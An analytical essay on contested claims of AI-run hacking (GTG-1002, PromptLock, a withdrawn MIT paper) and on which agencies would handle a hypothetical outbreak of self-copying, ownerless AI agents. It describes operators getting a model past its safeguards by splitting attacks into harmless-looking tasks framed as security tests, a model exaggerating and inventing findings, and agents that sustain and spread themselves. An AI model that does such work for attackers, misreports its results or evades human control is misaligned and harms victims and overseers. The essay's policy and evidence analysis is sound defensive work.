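Some critics also suspect a political motive. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would drive open models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because his employer published open models. His accusation also fits the case poorly, since Anthropic's report described the misuse of its own closed model.

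### Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90%

LeCun was responding to Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, its name for the Chinese state-sponsored group that it says used Claude for spying. The group attacked about 30 companies and government agencies in 2025, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators chose the targets and told Claude it was helping with legitimate security tests. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and Claude carried them out with ordinary open-source hacking tools. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take.

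Anthropic wrote that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. The company based this estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human hacker could match. Anthropic did not publish the counts behind the percentage or explain what it counted as a unit of work.

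The speed of the requests shows that nobody typed each one by hand. It is weaker evidence of how much the model decided, because a simple scanning program also works faster than a person. Anthropic could presumably read Claude's side of the operation, which would be much better evidence, but it published no transcripts.

The human share of the work also depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The human share would be between about 1% and 14% of the total time. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that a human stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. If the work were measured by those decisions, the human share would be close to 100%.

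Anthropic's descriptions of what the figure measured varied. The full report applied it to "tactical operations" and the summary to "the campaign". In December, Anthropic's Logan Graham told two House subcommittees that it referred to the human tasks an effective attack requires, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The invitation to that hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), more cautiously called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". Anthropic's summary also wrongly claimed a speed of thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day.

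### What the critics said about GTG-1002

Many critics objected mainly to the lack of evidence. Kostas T, a security consultant, complained that Anthropic had described the AI's abilities at length without giving defenders a single indicator of compromise. djnn wrote that Anthropic's report "smells like bullshit" and that outsiders could verify very little of it. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) says that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information. The researcher Kevin Beaumont suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators because they would have shown how ordinary the attack was. He thought existing tools would probably detect the attack.

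These complaints are fair, although Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The victims may therefore have received indicators privately, but everyone else had to rely on the company's account.

Other critics doubted that an AI could have done so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. But Anthropic's figure is the share of the work that the AI did, and a model can do most of the work and still fail often, as Claude did. Anthropic reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results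 carefully, which is hard to reconcile with reviews of two to ten minutes.

Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. That depends on how many attacks a team could have attempted without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team without AI can attack four targets in a month and gets into half of them. With AI, it attacks 30 and gets into 10%. It has then broken into three organisations instead of two, despite the lower success rate.

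The researcher known as the Grugq jokingly asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. The argument is weak, since hackers can use whichever tool suits them. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report "marketing guff" but also called AI "a super boost". According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the critics broadly agreed that AI speeds up hacking.

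Little independent evidence has emerged since. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the SANS training institute, Lee described the campaign as "something that actually happened". He also wrote of about 30 American targets, whereas Anthropic had described targets around the world. MITRE, a non-profit, added the campaign to its public catalogue of hacking methods. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists more than 20 techniques, which gives defenders some of the detail djnn had asked for. But it appears to draw on Anthropic's own account, so it doesn't independently confirm the campaign. It also attributes the campaign only to a "likely China nexus" actor.

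Anthropic has become more forthcoming. In 2026 it published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) then presented case studies from eight months of activity. In that report, Anthropic claimed that humans often oversaw operations rather than carrying them out themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). These reports make GTG-1002 look less like an isolated case, but they come from the same company that reported it.

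The campaign very likely happened, since Anthropic had told victims and authorities who could have contradicted it. The 80 to 90% figure is best read as the company's impression of how the work was divided.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Ordinary ransomware carries finished code, but PromptLock carried written instructions for a language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. As PromptLock ran, the model wrote small programs to list and inspect the victim's files, copy some of them out and encrypt them.

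ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. They came from a research team at New York University. Md Raz, the lead researcher, told CyberScoop that his team had uploaded the program during its final tests, and that ESET discovered it without knowing where it came from (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*). The researchers contacted ESET, which added a note to its announcement on 3 September.

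In its original announcement, ESET (2025) said that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. Accounts that treat this as a humiliation for ESET are therefore too harsh, such as iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, which says the firm had taken the files for the work of criminals. ESET still encouraged alarm by adding in its press release that the threat was "very real". Raz said that reports of malware "in the wild" had led to the widespread coverage, and he called the upload a stroke of luck.

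ESET maintains that its findings are valid and that PromptLock remains the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. NYU Tandon says in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that the program "was not actual malware". They disagree mostly about terminology. PromptLock could do what ransomware does, but it was not evidence that any criminal had built AI-powered ransomware.

It was also a long way from an outbreak. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker already had access to the victim's computer, and their design left out spreading across a network, evading security software, and negotiating or collecting a ransom. Once started, it did run without a human, and it needed no special tricks to get past a model's safety training. Much like Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign, the model was given only one harmless-looking task at a time,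 although it still refused a few.

The mistake about PromptLock's origin lasted only about a week, partly because ESET had described the program in detail and published seven file hashes, so its developers could recognise their work. No outsider could have corrected Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 in that way.

### The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper

The weakest of the disputed claims came from the most respectable source, MIT's business school. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the school, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells cyber-risk products.

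Siegel and colleagues had a list of 2,811 ransomware attacks. They did not count the attacks in which someone had used AI. Instead they classed certain criminal groups as "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups, which gave

2,272 / 2,811 = 80.83%.

The paper names eight such groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The result depends entirely on whether the paper labelled those eight groups correctly. For four of them, including LockBit and RansomHub, the two largest, it cites advisories from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. None of the advisories mentions AI, as Gooding (2025) notes on the website of the security company Socket. Without these four groups, 565 attacks remain, or 20% of the total. For a fifth group, Akira, the paper cites a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash" AI attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers. Without Akira,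 the figure falls to 251 attacks, or 9%. Even that would be too high if the other three groups had used AI in only some of their attacks.

The paper also described WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both spread by methods that their programmers had fixed in advance.

The statistic still spread. In September, Sivesind (2025) said in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that at the end of October, Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, ridiculed the paper, and MIT Sloan withdrew it. A note on Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on the school's website, says the school removed references to a paper "that is being updated following recent reviews".

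In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont also said that firms that investigate real break-ins keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated. He concluded that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing".

### How experts received the replication tests of October 2026

Anthropic's paper of October 2026, in which agents installed AI software across a simplified network, had a more mixed reception. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, spoke of "vendor exaggeration". The timing encouraged suspicion, because Anthropic officially filed to sell shares to the public soon afterwards.

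The most detailed criticism came from Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s. He helped write a 2017 study of Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers whose 2016 attack cut off many users from Amazon, Twitter and other sites. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says he expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts they will take the form or have the consequences Anthropic described.

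Bailey thinks "self-replicating" is the wrong word for what Anthropic tested. A worm puts a complete copy of itself on each new machine, but he expects an AI botnet to install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Defenders might be able to disable many such machines at once by blocking those instructions.

Bailey also thinks AI will change the economics of botnets more than the techniques. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but a programmer had to adapt it to each new type of chip. An AI could do that work instead, though he doesn't think Anthropic showed this convincingly. If adapting the software costs $1,000 in a programmer's time and each hijacked device earns the criminal $2, a type of device is worth attacking only if the criminal can hijack at least 500 of them. If an agent can do the job for $20, ten are enough, so many more devices would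 become worth attacking, even with existing techniques.

Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, shared Anthropic's concern. He had expected to become really worried around the summer of 2027, and thought Anthropic might know something he didn't. He suggested that AI companies publish such warnings because they fear that competitors will be reckless. His company works with AI laboratories, so he isn't a disinterested judge either. But Anthropic's advice did little to promote its products, because nobody needs to buy Claude to follow it. Anthropic recommended that internet providers warn customers with infected devices and restrict their access, as some did against Mirai, and it pointed to Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords.

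### Whether the doubters were right

Doubts about the evidence have largely proved justified. The MIT statistic had almost no evidence to support it. Criminals did not create PromptLock, although ESET never claimed they did. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have checked the figure of 80 to 90%.

Later attacks have weakened doubts about what AI can do. In November 2025, Ars Technica wrote that automating a complex chain of hacking tasks with little human involvement "remains elusive". Eight months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a human directing them, and outside investigators read the transcripts. The agents used against Taiwan also broke into government accounts, although people did more of the work in that attack.

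The later results don't prove the earlier claims. Models improved quickly between September 2025 and July 2026, so Tentler could have been right about the earlier models. In addition, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model with some safeguards off, which criminals could not have rented.

Beaumont's remark about ransomware was too sweeping when he made it. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* had reported that criminals were using AI for encryption and extortion, and in August 2025 Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude against at least 17 organisations. But Beaumont was right about how attackers get in. Weak passwords were enough in Taiwan and in some of Anthropic's own incidents. A company that strengthens its passwords is safer whether the attacker is a person or an agent.

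### What the security firm would have to publish

The firm that found the example outbreak would probably give it a memorable name and call it the first of its kind. It would put the number 4,000 in the headline and mention that its own product detects the agents. All of this could be accurate, but each claim needs separate evidence.

| The firm's claim | What it would need to publish or share | Who could check it |
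|---|---|---|
| There are 4,000 copies | Its counting method and a dated list of addresses | Hosting companies |
| An AI model runs them | The harness and some complete logs | Rival firms and outside laboratories |
| They pay their own way | Account or wallet records showing income and server payments | Banks and police |
| They copy themselves | Logs of several copies from start to finish, including every command received | Outside laboratories, by rerunning the agent |
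| Nobody controls them | Traffic records for a stated period, and an admission that a hidden channel is possible | Rival firms and police |

An honest firm could most easily go wrong in counting the copies. If it counted internet addresses over a month and every copy moved once in that time, 4,000 addresses would mean only 2,000 copies.

Some familiar indicators would also work badly. A hash of the model's weights would match every lawful download of the model too. If the agents rewrite their own scripts, a hash of one script may not match the next. Payment details and the addresses the copies contact would be more useful, though the agents could change those too.

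The firm would have good reason to withhold some material, because anyone could use a working harness to start a second outbreak. The New York University team withheld many of its files for this reason. The firm could give the harness to a few vetted laboratories and publish only its hash, so that people could later confirm that the laboratories had all examined the same file. If a rival firm then found the copies on its own customers' servers, the claim would no longer depend on one company's word.

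### What too much doubt would cost

Suppose hosting companies dismiss the announcement as marketing and do nothing for three weeks. At 120 new copies a day, the 4,000 copies would become 6,520. If the companies had deleted 100 a day from the start, there would be 4,420. During those weeks the agents would also commit more fraud, and server logs that could identify whoever launched the agents might disappear.

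The hosting companies could act without believing the firm's whole account, because searching their own servers for the published addresses might take a few hours and they would lose little if the firm was wrong. A government considering sanctions would need far better evidence.

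## Which government agency would take charge

The security firm that found the example outbreak would have to report it, and its choice of agency would depend on what it thought it had found. Police handle fraud and hijacked servers. An intelligence agency would be interested if the firm suspected a foreign state, and whoever oversees AI developers would be interested if the agents seemed to act without orders.

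The first agency to arrive can then strengthen the explanation it was called in to investigate, because it collects the evidence its own work requires. Detectives trace money, intelligence officers look for links to foreign groups, and AI testers study the model. After a month, each agency might have plenty of evidence about its own explanation and almost none about the others.

Reporting rules can have the same effect. Under the European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, cloud and data-centre companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. Where applicable, they must state whether they suspect unlawful or malicious acts, but they don't have to consider whether an AI agent acted without orders. Similarly, American officials couldn't call the outbreak a "control incident" until they knew nobody had ordered the agents' actions.

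### Three kinds of ownership

An agency "owns" an outbreak, in the sense used here, if it decides what the government does next.

| | Cybercrime | National security | AI regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Who committed an offence? | Which adversary is behind this, and what will it do next? | Did the developer build and release the model responsibly? |
| Legal powers | Searches, arrests, seizure of money and servers, usually with a court's approval | Spying and disruption abroad, sanctions | Demands for information, fines, limits on supplying a model |
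| Technical tools | Computer forensics, payment tracing | Intercepted messages, access to foreign networks | Model tests and reruns |
| Secrecy | Evidence often stays private until a trial | Evidence may stay classified for good | Trade secrets stay private, but findings can often come out |
| Blind spot | Copies that carry on after an arrest | Ordinary faults at home | The missing launcher, and weights that people have already downloaded |

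Some agencies belong in more than one column. The FBI, for example, investigates both ordinary fraud and foreign spying.

### Who does what in the United States

The basic American division of labour comes from Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016. The text, in the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), sets out three jobs:

- **Threat response.** The FBI leads for the Justice Department. It investigates, collects evidence, attributes the attack and looks for ways to disrupt it.
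- **Asset response.** The Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems and identifies others at risk. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, now does this work.
- **Intelligence support.** The Office of the Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat and identifies gaps in what the government knows.

Whichever agency hears of an incident first must quickly tell the others, which limits the advantage of hearing first. The FBI would still lead the search for a culprit. The directive gives it that role because serious incidents often have a possible link to a foreign state or some other link to national security. No agency is assigned to find out whether software pursued goals of its own.

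The strongest form of coordination, a joint group of the lead agencies, is for "significant" incidents, meaning those likely to do demonstrable harm to the economy, national security or public confidence, among other things. Small frauds might not qualify, but a frightening explanation of the outbreak could help it qualify by harming public confidence.

The directive still appears to be in force. An earlier Trump order on infrastructure left it out of a policy review, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. PYMNTS later relayed a report that the administration planned to review and perhaps revise the directive, but no replacement is publicly known.

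The agencies themselves have changed more. CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees on 19 November than in January 2025, according to congressional hearing figures cited in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Six days later, the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the White House also plans to move its own cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, but gave no completion date.

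Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, now has several of the relevant jobs. He runs the President's new AI task force and, as Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports, is filling in as National Cyber Director after Trump removed Sean Cairncross. Having one person in these jobs could help the agencies share evidence, but it could also spread an early mistake if Clayton settled on the wrong explanation.

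### The American bodies that deal with AI

Trump announced that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI, and it will also review how agencies learn of AI incidents. Under its charter, the force is to propose ways to strengthen the federal response using existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, so it is mainly an advisory and coordinating body.

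Speaking about AI that hacks websites, Clayton has already told developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said that after Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications to the State Department, the government told the company to help those affected and fix their systems.

That rule is easy to apply when a company runs its own agents. In the example outbreak, a stranger launched them, so Clayton would first have to decide whether the outbreak was the developer's "product". Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Trump has instead emphasised misuse, arguing that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors. The two positions are compatible, but investigators would start with different people depending on which one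 they followed.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to TechTarget's *Security worries and warnings as AI use expands*. CAISI would be well placed to rerun a captured agent, but it can't arrest anyone or seize a server. The department also administers export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June.

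The FTC can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. That would cover a developer that misrepresented its safeguards, but it would be little use against someone who launched the agents anonymously.

### What officials asked in 2026

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave no specific details of the national security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

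In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The government had shown that it could get a closed model switched off within hours. Such an order would not switch off a model whose weights people had already downloaded, and American export rules generally exempt technology that anyone can already obtain.

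After the July attack on Hugging Face, attention moved to the developers. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. At the end of that month, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

In November, the FBI and CISA concentrated on misuse. On the 13th, the FBI warned that hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source tool in which several AI agents carry out an operator's instructions. In some intrusions, hackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). The FBI told organisations how to protect themselves and asked them to report suspicious activity.

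Amazon published its own findings on ARTEX the same day. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Amazon's description of a "self-sustaining operation" that used stolen keys to AI services to search for more keys. The operation was closer to a self-sustaining agent than the July incidents were, because it obtained some of its own computing power. But Amazon thought, with moderate confidence, that groups linked to China were behind the activity. The published accounts don't show that the agents could have continued without those groups.

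CISA then warned about ARTEX and similar tools on 30 November. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes CISA as saying that the tools increase attackers' speed and scale but don't change their methods or the weaknesses they target.

| Body | Main question | What it left aside |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Which people may use these models? | What agents might do without orders |
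| FTC | Probably whether AI companies dealt fairly and honestly with consumers | Agents with no company behind them |
| Senator Hawley | What was OpenAI's responsibility for the July attack? | Outbreaks that no company can switch off |
| FBI | How are hackers using ARTEX, and how can organisations resist it? | Whether agents might continue after their operators leave |
| CISA | How can organisations reduce, detect and contain attacks? | Who launched the agents, and why |
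| Super Intelligence Force | How should companies report incidents and repair the harm? | Who acts when no company is in control |

These questions were reasonable for the cases each body faced, but they apply only if an operator or a developer is still in charge of the agents.

### Brussels and London

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the European Union. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay. The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and developers of open-weight models above that level have the same duty. A voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. Article 73 will place a separate reporting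 duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

The example outbreak might not count as a serious incident. The definition includes deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, and thousands of small frauds might fit only the last. The developer of a downloaded model might first learn of the outbreak from the news.

The European Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not reach the copies already running. National police would have to look for whoever launched the agents, with support from Europol, which can't make arrests itself.

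Britain divides the work among three bodies. The AI Security Institute tests models, mostly with developers' voluntary cooperation, and has no power to punish developers. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations and helps victims. The National Crime Agency investigates and arrests suspects, and can disrupt their networks. In February 2024, it led an international operation that took control of the ransomware group LockBit's systems.

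A victim who reports the outbreak to the Cyber Security Centre may also have to notify a regulator, because a report to the centre does not fulfil other legal duties. The centre has told AI developers that they should always be able to "pull the plug" on their agents, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. This is good advice for a company testing its own agents, but in the example outbreak, the only person who might be able to shut the agents down is missing.

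### RAND's exercise with an unknown culprit

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which the think tank RAND tested how officials might respond to an AI attack when they don't know who is behind it. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the President on national security. Seven had held or still held such posts, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts.

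In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the organisers did not say who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The participants wanted different responses depending on who or what they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and tried to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and immediate work with China to lock down networks if the cause was rogue agents. They thought the government could not do all of this at once, so a wrong first guess could have ruled out the right response.

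They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

RAND tested how people make decisions without knowing who or what is behind an attack, not whether investigators can find out. The participants had no weights or logs, and the organisers told them the culprit. The researchers also chose to emphasise loss of control, and no comparison group knew the culprit from the start. The exercise is weak evidence of how a real government would behave, especially in an outbreak where the agents committed small frauds and killed nobody.

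Participants wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither the plan nor the means to carry it out. This finding doesn't depend much on the details of the scenario.

### The example outbreak's first 30 days

This is a prediction of what each kind of owner would do if it worked mostly alone.

| | Cybercrime | National security | AI regulation |
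|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | Asks hosting and payment companies to keep their records | Compares the servers and messages with those of known foreign groups | Identifies the model and contacts its developer |
| Days 4–14 | Traces the first account to a victim of identity theft and obtains warrants for some servers | Looks for orders or payments from a state and classifies what it finds | Reruns captured copies with and without "keep running" |
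| Days 15–30 | Freezes some of the agents' money but has no suspect | Reports low confidence that any state was involved | Learns how readily the model sustains itself and asks for tests of future models |
| Likely public message | Criminals are using AI | A foreign state may be responsible | The developer should have tested its model |

The outbreak could keep growing even if all three did their jobs well. At the earlier rates of 120 new copies and 100 deletions a day, the 4,000 copies would grow to 4,600 by day 30.

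The agencies also need each other's evidence. If the FBI gave CAISI a captured copy in the first week, the reruns could begin while detectives were still tracing payments. Officials can investigate two explanations at once. They did so after November's ground stop, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed on 2 December to an improperly configured router, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*.

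### Agents that belong to nobody

The closest precedent for removing ownerless software is PlugX, a hacking tool used by Chinese state-backed hackers. One version spread by itself on USB sticks, even after its operators abandoned the server that controlled it. In September 2023, the French security firm Sekoia took over that server's internet address for $7. French authorities and the FBI later used the address to send PlugX a command to delete itself. The Justice Department says the FBI obtained nine warrants and cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks between August 2024 and January 2025.

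So the FBI can remove software from other people's machines if a court agrees. But the PlugX clean-up ended 16 months after Sekoia took over the malware's central address. It also relied on that address and a built-in delete command, and the copies in the example outbreak may have neither.

The US government has since gained another way to disrupt networks abroad. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 lets vetted American companies, under government supervision, break into and damage the systems of foreign criminal organisations. Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that the target can't be part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. Officials presume that a group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so crime is the default explanation. The memorandum may still not apply to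 this outbreak, because 4,000 copies left behind by one missing person may not count as a criminal organisation.

Other powers have similar limits:

| Power or policy | What it requires | Why the outbreak may fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| FBI clean-up | A warrant, and machines within an American court's reach | Many copies are probably abroad |
| August memorandum | A foreign criminal organisation | The launcher may be American, or one person acting alone |
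| CISA's new strategy | Intruders in critical infrastructure | Many hijacked servers may belong to small firms |
| EU recall | A developer that supplies the model in Europe | The copies already have the weights |
| British "pull the plug" advice | An operator who can stop the agents | The launcher is missing |

CISA's 2030 strategy calls for the agency to seek out and remove intruders (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*, 2026). The strategy covers part of the gap, but an AI agent can avoid it by running on servers that nobody considers critical.

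A single takedown might not be enough either. In 2020, the American military's Cyber Command and a company with a court's approval knocked out 94% of the servers behind TrickBot, a criminal botnet, according to Mondaq's *Private Sector Hackers*. TrickBot recovered and operated until 2022. Removing 94% of the 4,000 copies in the example outbreak would leave 240. The original 4,000 made 120 new copies a day, a daily growth rate of 3% before subtracting removals. If the 240 survivors grew at the same rate and nobody deleted any more, there would be 4,000 again after about 95 days.

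Somebody would therefore have to keep a shared list of the copies, delete them in every country and decide when the outbreak was over. No American, European or British body described here is responsible for all three tasks. In August, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared system for tracking and reporting rogue agents, according to the newsletter AI Central, but a list alone would not remove them.

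In the United States, the joint group under the 2016 directive could take on the work without a new law, because any two agencies that regularly take part in federal cyber coordination can ask for it to be formed. But the group would have to rely on its members' existing powers, since the directive gives it none of its own.
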